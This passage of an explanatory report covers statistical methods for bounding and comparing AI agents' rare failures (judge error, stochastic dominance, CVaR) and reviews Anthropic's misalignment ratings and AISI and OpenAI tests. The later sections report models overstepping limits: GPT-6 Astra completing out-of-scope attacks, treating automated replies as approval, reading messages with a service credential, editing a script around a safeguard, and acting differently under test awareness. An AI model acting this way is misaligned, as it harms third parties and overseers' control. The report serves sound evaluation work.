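In the example, the correction recovers the 0.01 per cent exactly. But if the evaluator measures f as 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the corrected rate is 0.11 per cent, which is 11 times the true rate. If the measured f is 1.1 per cent, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring f to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 3.8 million acceptable runs with reliable labels, so the correction requires as much data as the rule of three. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because r − f is then close to zero.

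If a judge catches only one violation in five, 3 million runs without a flag give a bound of 5 in a million instead of 1 in a million. Calculating that bound requires knowing what share of violations the judge catches. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-service and other transaction agents, concludes that a flagged rate of 0 per cent cannot bound the true rate without independent data from people.

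Judge errors could explain part of the increase that Angell and colleagues found. If a judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one of 10,000 answers for 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that errors were rarer than this. The judge flagged answers from that model for only 17.9 per cent of requests, so if errors are spread evenly, it can't have wrongly flagged much more than one answer in 50,000. That error rate is too low to produce the 74 per cent found for Llama-3.1-8B.

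A judge's errors may depend on how a model writes. In a check of 500 answers for *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety methods for models that process speech, a judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers as unsafe. All 43 began with a refusal and then discussed the subject harmlessly. A model that explains its refusals can therefore look more dangerous than one that refuses in a single sentence.

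Evaluators can do without the judge when software can check the outcome. For the file agent, a program can compare the customer records before and after each night. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses mechanically verified violations as a lower bound. It adds the judge's flags for a higher estimate and reports the corrected figure only as a sensitivity analysis. When no mechanical check is possible, people can review every flagged run. This removes most false alarms but doesn't catch violations the judge missed. With 3 million runs and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 runs.

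### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Duffey separates the search for failures from the estimation of risk. Evaluators may use any method to find failures, including attacks by other models and deliberately dangerous scenarios, but they must calculate published figures under a declared distribution, either that of the original generator or a stated stress distribution. Red-team scenarios can therefore show that certain failures are possible, but not how often they will occur.

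Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, and may miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Its findings can still improve an estimate. For example, once a search has found the clock fault, the evaluators can include more clock faults in their importance sampling and weight them correctly.

Duffey makes an exception when the weights are unavailable, saying that evaluators should then treat results from a source that favours known hazards as "conservative upper bounds". Such results often are upper bounds. In the example with broken links in half of the runs, the unweighted failure rate is 25 per cent, far above the true 0.005 per cent, but a bound that high is of little use.

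But the claim is not always true, and it can fail for the most carefully tested hazards. Suppose the company repairs the agent so that it destroys records on only one broken-link night in 100,000. The clock fault remains and causes a violation on 2 nights in 10,000. The evaluators put a broken link in every run and never change the clock. Even with unlimited runs, their unweighted failure rate would be 0.001 per cent, while the true rate is 0.02 per cent, so the supposed upper bound is 20 times too low. Developers tend to fix the hazards they know about, so a stress test built from those hazards may be easier for the agent than ordinary use.

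A valid bound is possible if the evaluators take a known fraction λ of their runs from the declared generator. The failure rate across all runs is then at least λ times the true rate, so

true violation probability ≤ (failure rate across all runs) / λ

With λ at one half, the bound is twice the unweighted rate. The evaluators must also allow for chance. If they see no failures in N runs, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/(λN). They would get the same bound from the ordinary runs alone, so stress runs without failures don't tighten it.

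Arief and colleagues obtain an upper bound in another way. They learn a region of scenarios that contains every failure and perhaps some safe scenarios, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole region. The region contains every failure only under the strong assumption that making a failing scenario more extreme never makes it safe. This may hold for the speed and distance of an approaching car. It is much harder to justify for requests to a language model, which have no obvious scale from mild to extreme, and where a small change of wording can raise or lower the rate of harmful answers a thousandfold.

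## Comparing policies with different outcome profiles

An institution that has estimated the outcome profiles of several policies can choose easily if one policy does better in every respect. More often, one policy has fewer disasters and another earns more in ordinary conditions. Comparison methods that make few assumptions about the chooser are hard to dispute, but they leave many pairs of policies unranked. Adding assumptions nearly always makes it possible to identify a best policy, but which policy is best then depends on the assumptions.

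### Duffey's two policies

Duffey's 20-step example, in which conditions have a 2 per cent chance of turning bad at each step, is small enough to calculate exactly. The aggressive policy gains 1.2 in a normal step and the cautious policy gains 1.0. If conditions turn at the start of step k, their total utilities, including the aggressive policy's penalty of 10, are:

aggressive: 1.2(k − 1) − 2(21 − k) − 10

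cautious: 1.0(k − 1) − 2(21 − k)

| When conditions turn | Probability | Aggressive total | Cautious total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2.00% | −50.0 | −40 |
| Step 2 | 1.96% | −46.8 | −37 |
| Step 3 | 1.92% | −43.6 | −34 |
| Step 4 | 1.88% | −40.4 | −31 |
| Step 5 | 1.84% | −37.2 | −28 |
| Steps 6 to 20 | 23.6% | −34.0 to 10.8 | −25 to 17 |
| Never | 66.8% | 24 | 20 |

A run is a violation if its total is −40 or lower. The exact results are close to the ones Duffey got from 200,000 simulated runs of each policy:

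| | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utility, exact | 8.80 | 8.86 |
| Mean utility, simulated | 8.75 | 8.87 |
| Violation probability | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| CVaR at 5% | 47.4 | 37.6 |

The figures match only if conditions can stop being normal before the first reward. If the first step were always normal, the cautious policy's worst total would be −37 and it would have no violations.

Duffey's example shows that policies with nearly equal means can carry very different risks. But risk and average performance do not conflict in this example, because the cautious policy also has the higher mean. A manager who looked only at the mean would pick the same policy as one who applied Duffey's limits. Duffey later describes a case where expected utility favours an agent that acts alone and the limits favour one that defers to a human, but he gives no figures for it.

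A slightly higher reward for the aggressive policy creates the conflict. At each step that begins in normal conditions, this policy has a 98 per cent chance of gaining 0.2 more than the cautious policy and a 2 per cent chance of losing 10 more, so it averages 0.004 less. It would have the higher mean if its reward were above about 1.204 instead of 1.2. With a reward of 1.3, its mean is 10.4, compared with 8.9 for the cautious policy, but its violation probability is still 7.8 per cent and its CVaR is 47.3.

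The violation probabilities also depend heavily on the cut-off:

| Total that counts as a violation | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| −30 or lower | 13.2% | 7.8% |
| −40 or lower | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| −41 or lower | 5.9% | 0 |

The cautious policy's violations all end at exactly −40, so lowering the cut-off by one point removes them, as does changing "−40 or lower" to "below −40". The cautious policy looks safer in every row, but the aggressive policy's violation probability is 1.7 times as high in the first row, and the ratio is infinite in the last because the cautious policy's probability is zero. Anyone who reports such a ratio should therefore report it for several cut-offs.

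### Stochastic dominance

One policy has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if its probability of a loss above x is at least as low for every x, and lower for at least one. Its violation probability is therefore at least as low wherever the institution sets the cut-off. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should choose it over the other policy, whatever their attitude to risk.

First-order dominance uses only the order of the outcomes, so it works with severity grades. If the company and its customers agree on which outcomes are worse but disagree about how bad each one is, the result holds for both. However, first-order dominance cannot rank two policies when each does better at some cut-off. Neither of Duffey's policies dominates the other, because only the aggressive policy can earn more than 20.

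*Second-order stochastic dominance* requires stronger assumptions about the loss scale than first-order dominance, but it ranks more pairs of policies. One policy dominates another to second order if its CVaR is no higher than the other's for every fraction α of worst cases, up to α = 1, where CVaR is the mean loss. Every risk-averse chooser then prefers the dominant policy or is indifferent, as Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues explain in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023). "Risk-averse" here means that an extra unit of utility matters no more to the chooser when the total is high than when it is low.

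The cautious policy passes this test in Duffey's original example. Both policies have their worst runs when conditions turn early, so the two columns of totals can be compared row by row. The cautious policy is ahead by 10 if conditions turn at step 1, and still ahead by 6.2 if they turn at step 20. It is behind by 4 if they never turn. Weighting each gap by its probability and adding from the worst case upwards gives a running advantage for the cautious policy:

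| Share of runs included, worst first | Running advantage |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 |
| 33.2% | 2.74 |
| 100% | 0.07 |

The advantage never falls below zero, so no risk-averse chooser has a reason to prefer the aggressive policy. With a reward of 1.3, the last figure would be −1.56 and neither policy would dominate. A chooser would then pick the aggressive policy if they cared mostly about the average and the cautious one if they cared mostly about the worst cases.

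Second-order dominance also ranks the small-loss, medium-loss and large-loss policies, which have equal expected severity. The small-loss policy dominates the other two, and the medium-loss policy dominates the large-loss policy even though they have the same CVaR at 5 per cent.

No finite test can fully establish either kind of dominance, because both definitions cover even the rarest outcomes, and a disaster too rare to appear in the test could reverse the result.

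### Dominance between language models

For several years, researchers have compared machine-learning systems by dominance. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022), for example, ranked classifiers on 16 data sets by several criteria at once. Nitsure and colleagues applied the approach to language models, partly in response to a common measure, *mean win rate*, which is how often a model's score beats those of other models.

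A win rate does not measure the size of each win. If Duffey's two policies face the same conditions in every run, the aggressive policy wins 66.8 per cent of the time, because conditions usually stay normal. It wins each of those runs by 4 and loses the others by 6.2 to 10. A ranking by win rate would put it first, although every risk-averse chooser should prefer the cautious policy.

Nitsure and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared 12 models on about 5,000 instructions. Flan-T5, an openly available model from Google, ranked sixth by mean win rate but near the bottom by dominance. To combine eight automatic measures of how well an answer followed its instruction into one score, they replaced each result with its position among all the models' results. Using positions removes the need for a common unit but hides how bad the worst answers are, because an answer in last place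 gets the same position whether it is slightly or vastly worse than the next one.

In a second comparison, five models completed about 20,000 sentence openings, and software rated how toxic the completions were. MPT-30B ranked best and Llama 2 70B worst, and the first- and second-order rankings agreed. These models are several generations old, so the method is more interesting than the rankings.

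Strict dominance is rare in such data, so Nitsure and colleagues also measured how close one model comes to dominating another. Let Q(t) be the score that a fraction t of a model's results fall at or below. For first-order dominance of X over Y, the violation ratio is

ε = ∫ max(Q_Y(t) − Q_X(t), 0)² dt / ∫ (Q_Y(t) − Q_X(t))² dt

A ratio of 0 means that X dominates Y, and a ratio of 1 means that Y dominates X. In Duffey's original example, the ratio for the cautious policy over the aggressive one is 0.32. Nitsure and colleagues tried tolerances of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4, and the cautious policy would "almost" dominate only at 0.4.

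To avoid choosing a tolerance, they also ranked models by comparing their ratios with each other. This always produces a ranking, even when no model dominates another. With the aggressive reward at 1.3, the cautious policy's first-order ratio is 0.56, which ranks the aggressive policy first, but its second-order ratio, which uses running totals like those in the last table, is 0.12, which ranks the cautious policy first. The choice between the policies depends on attitude to risk, and either ranking alone would hide this.

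Some harms have no common unit, and an analyst may prefer to measure them separately. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the stochastic dominance tests to several measures at once. One model dominates another if their results can be paired so that the first is at least as good on every measure in every pair. The comparison therefore reflects which harms occur together. Suppose policy X leaks data and destroys records in the same 1 per cent of runs, while policy Y leaks data in 1 per cent of runs and destroys records in a different 1 per cent. The policies tie on each harm separately, but X has more runs without harm and Y never has both harms in the same run, so neither dominates.

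*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lets the ranking of models vary with the type of prompt, and leaves models unranked where the data don't support an order. This suits a company that can choose which model handles each request.

Dominance can also serve as a training target. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, started from a method called Safe RLHF, which trains a language model to be helpful while keeping the average harm score of its answers below a limit. They replaced the limit on the average with a requirement based on first-order dominance over a reference model:

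∫ max(Q_ref(t) − Q_new(t), 0) dt ≥ κ

Here Q is a harm score, so lower is better. The integral counts only the places where the new model is better than the reference model and ignores those where it is worse. A new model that lowered the harm score by 20 in 60 per cent of answers and raised it by 100 in the worst 1 per cent would score 12 and pass a requirement of κ = 10, even though it does not dominate the reference model. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the opposite gap, which counts the places where the new model is worse, to fall to zero, and they expect this to happen near the end of training.

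Researchers trained several versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with different weights on the worst answers. The version weighted like CVaR did better than the Safe RLHF model on its worst answers but had a worse average harm score, so neither model dominates the other. The model that scored harm during training rated 97 per cent of this version's answers as safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, another judge rated its answer less harmful in 28.6 per cent of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9 per cent. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

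### Frontiers, limits, priorities and scores

When dominance does not rank the policies, an institution has to add assumptions. Suppose it considers a third policy in Duffey's example, with the aggressive reward at 1.3, and that the penalty of 10 applies only to a policy that is acting aggressively when conditions turn bad. This *delayed* policy acts cautiously for the first four steps, when bad conditions would last longest, and aggressively afterwards.

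| Policy | Mean utility | Violation probability | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10.4 | 7.8% | 47.3 |
| Delayed | 10.1 | 2.0% | 38.6 |
| Cautious | 8.9 | 2.0% | 37.6 |

A *frontier* contains every policy that no other policy matches or beats on all the reported figures. All three policies are on it. The original aggressive policy, with a reward of 1.2, would not be, because the cautious policy beats it on all three figures. Using a frontier removes bad options without weighting the figures, but it assumes that the figures include everything that matters, and it doesn't rank the remaining policies.

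Duffey's admissibility rule adds limits on violation probability and CVaR, and expected utility decides only among the policies that meet both. In this example, the limits determine the result completely:

| Limit on violation probability | Limit on CVaR | Admissible policies | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | All three | Aggressive |
| 5% | 40 | Delayed and cautious | Delayed |
| 5% | 38 | Cautious | Cautious |
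| 1% | 50 | None | Defer to a human, or do nothing |

Duffey calls the aggressive policy in his example inadmissible and the cautious one admissible, but he gives no numerical limits. The cautious policy passes only if the limits are at least 2.0 per cent and 37.6, and the aggressive policy fails only if the first limit is below 7.8 per cent or the second is below 47.4. He acknowledges that small changes to the limits can greatly change which policies are admissible, and he wants institutions to study this sensitivity.

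Sampling error can also determine whether a policy close to a limit passes. The cautious policy's true violation probability is exactly 2 per cent, so it would meet a 2 per cent limit, but Duffey's estimate from 200,000 runs was 2.035 per cent, which would fail. He lets the institution apply its limits to either the estimate or a conservative confidence bound, as long as it records which one it used.

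More seriously, the limit on violation probability can exclude a policy that all risk-averse choosers prefer. With limits of 5 per cent and 20, the large-loss policy is admissible, but the small-loss policy is not, because it fails 10 per cent of the time. Yet the small-loss policy has second-order dominance over the large-loss policy. Excluding it may be right if every violation is intolerable regardless of size. If severity matters, the institution could drop the limit on violation probability or apply it only to the worst events. This conflict cannot arise with first-order dominance if the line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes is a cut-off on the same loss, because the dominant policy is then at least as good on violation probability, CVaR and the mean.

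The institution could also give risk *strict priority* and compare expected utility only when policies tie on risk. Duffey mentions such an ordering as an option in his more detailed selection procedure. If the institution compares violation probability first and CVaR second, it chooses the cautious policy. The delayed policy has the same violation probability and a mean 1.2 higher, but its CVaR is worse by 1.0, so the institution never compares the means.

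Strict priority ranks every pair except exact ties, and estimated risks almost never tie exactly. Expected utility therefore hardly ever matters, and luck in the simulation can determine the order of two equally safe policies. The obvious remedy is to ignore small differences in risk, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose an institution ignores differences of less than 1 percentage point:

| Policy | Violation probability | Mean utility |
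|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0% | 5 |
| Q | 2.8% | 6 |
| R | 3.6% | 7 |

Q beats P and R beats Q, because the risks in each pair count as equal and the winner has the higher mean. But P beats R, because P's risk is 1.6 points lower, so the rankings form a cycle. Fixed bands, such as 2 to 3 per cent and 3 to 4 per cent, avoid the cycle, but they treat 2.99 and 3.01 per cent as different and 2.01 and 2.99 per cent as the same.

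A single score, commonly the mean minus w times the CVaR, can rank all the policies, where w is the weight on the worst cases. The aggressive policy scores highest if w is below about 0.04, the delayed policy if w is between 0.04 and 1.2, and the cautious policy if w is higher. The middle range is so wide here that people who disagree about w may still agree on the policy. Publishing such ranges is more useful than publishing the ranking for one weight.

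A score should at least respect dominance, but some popular ones do not. Nitsure and colleagues list the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of spread, as one that can contradict second-order dominance. For example, suppose one agent never saves anything, while a second saves $10 on one night in ten and nothing otherwise. The second agent is never worse, but its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so its mean minus its standard deviation is −2, while the first agent scores 0. Scores that subtract a multiple of CVaR instead avoid this mistake because they don't penalize unusually good results.

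### Eleven language models ranked by mean and CVaR

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, compared 11 language models by the tail of their harm scores as well as by the average. Each model answered the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects once. Three AI systems (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) judged the answers without being told which model wrote them. For each answer, the judges' ratings became four scores between 0 and 1, for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The combined score is the *cumulative log-risk*:

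L = −Σ ln(1 − hᵢ), summed over the four scores hᵢ

A score of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the total, 0.9 adds 2.3 and 0.99 adds 4.6, so L rises steeply for extreme answers. The table gives results for six of the models, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 (0.132–0.186) | 1.689 (1.306–1.999) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 (0.387–0.516) | 3.782 (3.301–4.247) |
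| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 (0.402–0.524) | 3.499 (3.152–3.831) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 (1.105–1.312) | 5.286 (4.954–5.606) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 (1.185–1.408) | 5.735 (5.110–6.495) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 (1.998–2.312) | 8.397 (6.895–10.171) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher CVaR, so their order depends on the measure. Their intervals overlap on both measures, though a paired test could still find a difference because both models answered the same prompts. Abhishek and colleagues ran paired tests on CVaR and could tell the models apart in 44 of the 55 pairs, but they don't publish the interval for this pair. The change in order may therefore be due to chance.

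It is also the only swap among all 55 pairs. Abhishek and colleagues present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a case where replacing the mean with CVaR changes the decision, but gpt-oss-120b ranks seventh and DeepSeek-Chat eighth on both measures. The paired interval for the difference in their CVaRs, −0.229 to 1.250, also includes zero.

The paper's published figures don't support its claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Whenever one model's CVaR is more than twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. One reason is that the worst 5 per cent of answers make up a large part of the mean, from about a fifth for Llama 3.1 405B to about half for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In this data set, CVaR adds information about how severe the worst answers are but ranks the models in almost the same order as the mean does.

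Abhishek and colleagues recommend using the results to exclude models above a chosen CVaR limit and to sort the rest into tiers, without ranking models whose results are too close to separate. But the data may not be precise enough to show which models meet the limit. At a limit of 3.6, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro passes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fails if the institution uses the estimates, but both fail if it uses the upper ends of the intervals.

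The scores depend on the judges, two of which were also among the models under evaluation. Removing either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel reversed the order of about three of the 55 pairs, and removing GPT-5.1 reversed none. The log-risk is not a calibrated measure of harm, so a CVaR twice as high doesn't mean twice as much harm. Newer models have also superseded the ones in the table, including the two that swapped places.

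### Conditions for a fair comparison

A difference between two outcome profiles may come from the tests instead of the policies. Duffey asks evaluators to test every policy with the same scenario generator, tools, human checks and horizon, and with the same random draws where possible.

Comparing policies can take far fewer runs when they share random draws. If each of Duffey's two policies runs in its own randomly drawn worlds, one may look better simply because conditions turned less often in its worlds. Running both in the same worlds mostly cancels this error. The policies' exact means differ by only 0.066, and detecting a difference of that size takes roughly 800,000 runs of each policy with separate draws but about 29,000 with shared draws. Duffey's published means differ by 0.121, which would be very unlikely for 200,000 runs with shared draws, so he seems to have used separate draws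 in this example.

Two agents whose simulations start from the same random seed will soon face different events if one uses three random numbers in a step and the other uses one. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the events themselves, such as which links are broken and when the index is rebuilt. With language models, the simplest form of pairing is to give every model the same prompts. In the comparison of 11 models, differences between prompts accounted for 25.8 per cent of the variation in scores and differences between models for only 13.9 per cent, so models tested on different prompts could easily have been ranked differently.

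The horizon affects violation probabilities even more strongly. Duffey's two policies give very different results if the cut-off stays at −40 and the length of the run changes:

| Length of run | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 20 steps | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| 40 steps | 27.6% | 24.6% |

Neither policy can lose 40 in 10 steps, but over 40 steps both usually lose that much if conditions worsen early, and the penalty of 10 makes less difference. Evaluators therefore have to choose a horizon that suits the planned use, and should not compare a short test of one agent with a long test of another.

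The scale of deployment also matters. Suppose one file agent destroys customer records on a given server on 0.1 per cent of nights, and another does so on 0.02 per cent. If the company trusts the second agent more and therefore installs it on 1,000 servers instead of 100, the expected number of violations doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 a night, even though the second agent is safer per server. A comparison should use the number of servers planned for each agent or, if both will do the same amount of work, the risk for that amount.

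A fair comparison also has to include how much usefulness a policy loses by being cautious. An agent that refuses every task never destroys records, and a model that refuses every difficult question gets a low harm score. Abhishek and colleagues didn't measure whether answers were useful, and they warn that some low scores in their table may come from refusals or evasive answers. Chittepu and colleagues measured helpfulness, and three of their versions, including the one weighted like CVaR, scored lower on it than Safe RLHF.

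Duffey lets an agent act, defer to a human or abandon the task, and he assigns a fixed cost to deferring and abandoning. The file agent shows why this cost belongs in the loss function. Suppose staff can check its list every night for $15 and catch nine broken links out of ten:

| Policy | Violation probability | Expected severity | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes files alone | 0.1% | $40 | −$8 |
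| Staff check every list | 0.01% | $4 | −$29 |
| Agent never deletes anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company put minimizing risk ahead of everything else, it would choose the agent that never deletes anything. If it instead chose the policy with the lowest average loss among those with a violation probability of at most 0.05 per cent, it would have staff check every list. If checking cost $40 a night instead of $15, the average loss with checks would rise to −$4. The company would still keep the checks under that limit, but without the limit it would let the agent work alone.

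Second-order stochastic dominance cannot rule out an agent that refuses every request. That agent's loss is always zero, so a policy can dominate it only if the policy never has a loss above zero, and almost every useful agent has at least a small chance of doing damage. To rule out constant refusal, an institution must therefore judge how much risk the benefits are worth. It can express that judgement as a minimum level of usefulness or as a weight in a score.

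Deferring to a human also carries risks. Duffey's three-way choice assumes that deferring removes the risk of catastrophe from acting alone, but elsewhere he says that human checks only reduce tail risk, by an amount that depends on how quickly and reliably people respond. Staff who receive a list every night may start approving it without reading it. If they catch only half of the broken links, the violation probability is 0.05 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, and the average loss is −$13. An evaluator who simulates perfect checkers would overstate the advantage of the agent that defers most often.

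## What developers and evaluators report about frontier models

Published statements about the risk of *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems, are usually either overall ratings in words, such as "very low", or counts of how often a model misbehaved in a test. The ratings cover catastrophes, but only the counts can be used in calculations, and each count is limited to certain events in one artificial setting.

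### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic rates the misalignment risk of its Claude models in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models deployed as of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophic outcomes. In a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used nearly the same wording and excluded threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role.

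This set of unacceptable outcomes is much narrower than Duffey's. An agent that destroys one customer's records, or a model that helps a criminal, could be unacceptable to the company that runs it without affecting Anthropic's rating.

Anthropic also gives a rating in the system card it publishes with each new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared within a month of each other. The blogger thezvi quotes the rating for Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5*. The last row below comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August.

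| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and an internal model | Low |

By July, Anthropic judged the risk to be higher than for earlier models but still described it as "very low", so the label alone did not show the increase.

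Anthropic based its Opus 5 rating partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated "very low". It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new concerning alignment properties. This comparison is reasonable evidence about how Opus 5 behaves in a given situation, but weaker evidence about total risk, which also depends on how much customers use the model.

### From "very low" to "low"

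Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, and it covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The relevant part concerns a model that uses its powerful access inside an organization to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, raising the risk of significant harm later. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including undermining safety research, planting back doors in code, escaping to outside computers and influencing decisions in major governments.

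The report contains a combining rule, and it is the expected severity in another form. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents, and divides it by kind of misalignment. For each kind, the harm is a product of three factors:

probability that the misalignment exists × harm expected from it × probability that nobody stops the harm

It then argues for a verbal grade on most of the factors. Misalignment is *pervasive* if it affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations and *context-dependent* if it appears only in some.

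| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Will someone stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Severe by definition | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Graded together with the harm | Low | Likely |

Two further claims are that the list of pathways is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The first serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, but it is harder to support because it rests mainly on a search for other pathways.

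Multiplying probabilities expressed in words gives a very uncertain result, because ordinary English allows different readings of the same words. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1 in 20, and "somewhat likely" to be stopped means 60 per cent. The chance of severe pervasive misalignment that nobody stops is then 2 per cent. If the words mean 1 in 1,000 and 75 per cent, the chance is 0.025 per cent, which is 80 times lower.

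The change from "very low" to "low" seems to concern probability more than severity. According to an article on the investing site Webull, Anthropic said it had observed models taking misaligned actions to try to complete difficult tasks, which is evidence about how often models misbehave. The harm in question was catastrophic both before and after the change, and Anthropic's stated reason doesn't suggest that it now expects a worse catastrophe. But the rating describes probability multiplied by severity, so the word alone can't show which of the two changed.

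The category's name and boundaries also changed along with the rating. The corresponding section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was called "Sabotage" in February and "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. Some of the difference in rating may therefore come from the new boundaries.

### An attack rate of 29.2 per cent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before and after their release. On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The whole test took place in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed such an attack:

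| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These percentages are violation probabilities for scenarios generated by AISI's simulation, where the unacceptable outcome is a completed attack on an out-of-scope target. They are subject to sampling error. If AISI ran each model 48 times, which would fit the percentages, Astra attacked in 14 runs and Sol in 3. The Wilson intervals would be about 18 to 43 per cent for Astra and 2 to 17 per cent for Sol. Astra's rate would then be fairly clearly higher than Sol's, but GPT-5.5, which completed no attacks, could still have a true rate of up to 6 per cent, about the same as Sol's observed rate.

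The rates depend on details of the test. AISI ran it with OpenAI's filters, which should block this kind of activity, switched off. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

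AISI considers the main limitation to be *simulation awareness*, where a model may notice signs that its surroundings are artificial and behave differently. This could skew results in either direction, since a model might attack more freely because it believes nobody can get hurt, or hold back because it believes somebody is watching.

Turning 29.2 per cent into a risk estimate would require at least three more quantities:

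expected damage per task = s × a × (1 − b) × d

Here s is the share of real tasks that offer a comparable opportunity, a is the attack rate in such tasks, b is the share of attacks that safeguards block, and d is the average damage from an attack that gets through. AISI's test estimates a. Suppose customers give the model a billion tasks. If one task in 100,000 offers the opportunity and safeguards block 99 per cent of attacks, about 29 attacks get through. If one task in 1,000 offers it and safeguards block 90 per cent, about 29,000 do. Both figures are consistent with the same test result, and neither accounts for d.

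These attacks have also happened outside simulations. In a separate exercise, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, and agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack in that incident. The incident shows that s and a are above zero for at least one model outside a simulation, but because it occurred during security testing, it is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would see one.

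Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes another AISI test, in which GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. None of those runs was a violation, because AISI had told the models to do this. The result measures what the models can do, which affects d and perhaps b. It does not measure how often they act without permission.

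### A test with the opposite ranking

OpenAI's own tests put the same two models in the opposite order. In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, based partly on a simulation of 54,218 tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports that the simulation produced 34 flags of severity three or higher for Astra and 73 for Sol. If each model ran all 54,218 tasks, this is about 6 flags per 10,000 tasks for Astra and 13 for Sol.

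Astra's rate was less than half of Sol's in one test and more than four times Sol's in the other. Both results can be right because the tests used different scenario generators. AISI built its test around a specific dangerous opportunity, while OpenAI's test covered a broad range of work in which such opportunities were presumably rare.

The overall ranking then depends on how common opportunities for violations are in real use. A simplified comparison assumes that the two tests count the same kind of violation and that every real task resembles one test or the other. Under those assumptions, Astra has the higher violation probability if more than about 3 tasks in 1,000 resemble AISI's, and Sol does if fewer do. Neither organization has published that share, and it probably differs between a security firm and a law office.

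Unlike the attack rate, OpenAI's count uses severity grades, but counting everything graded three or higher together still hides large differences. Astra's flagged cases included using a service credential to read workplace messages and changing a script to get around a safeguard on a live system. The second could do far more or far less damage than the first, depending on what the safeguard protected. The mix of failures also differed between models. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, even though it had fewer misalignment flags overall.

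Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It asked readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring.

### Tracing pathways from hazard to harm

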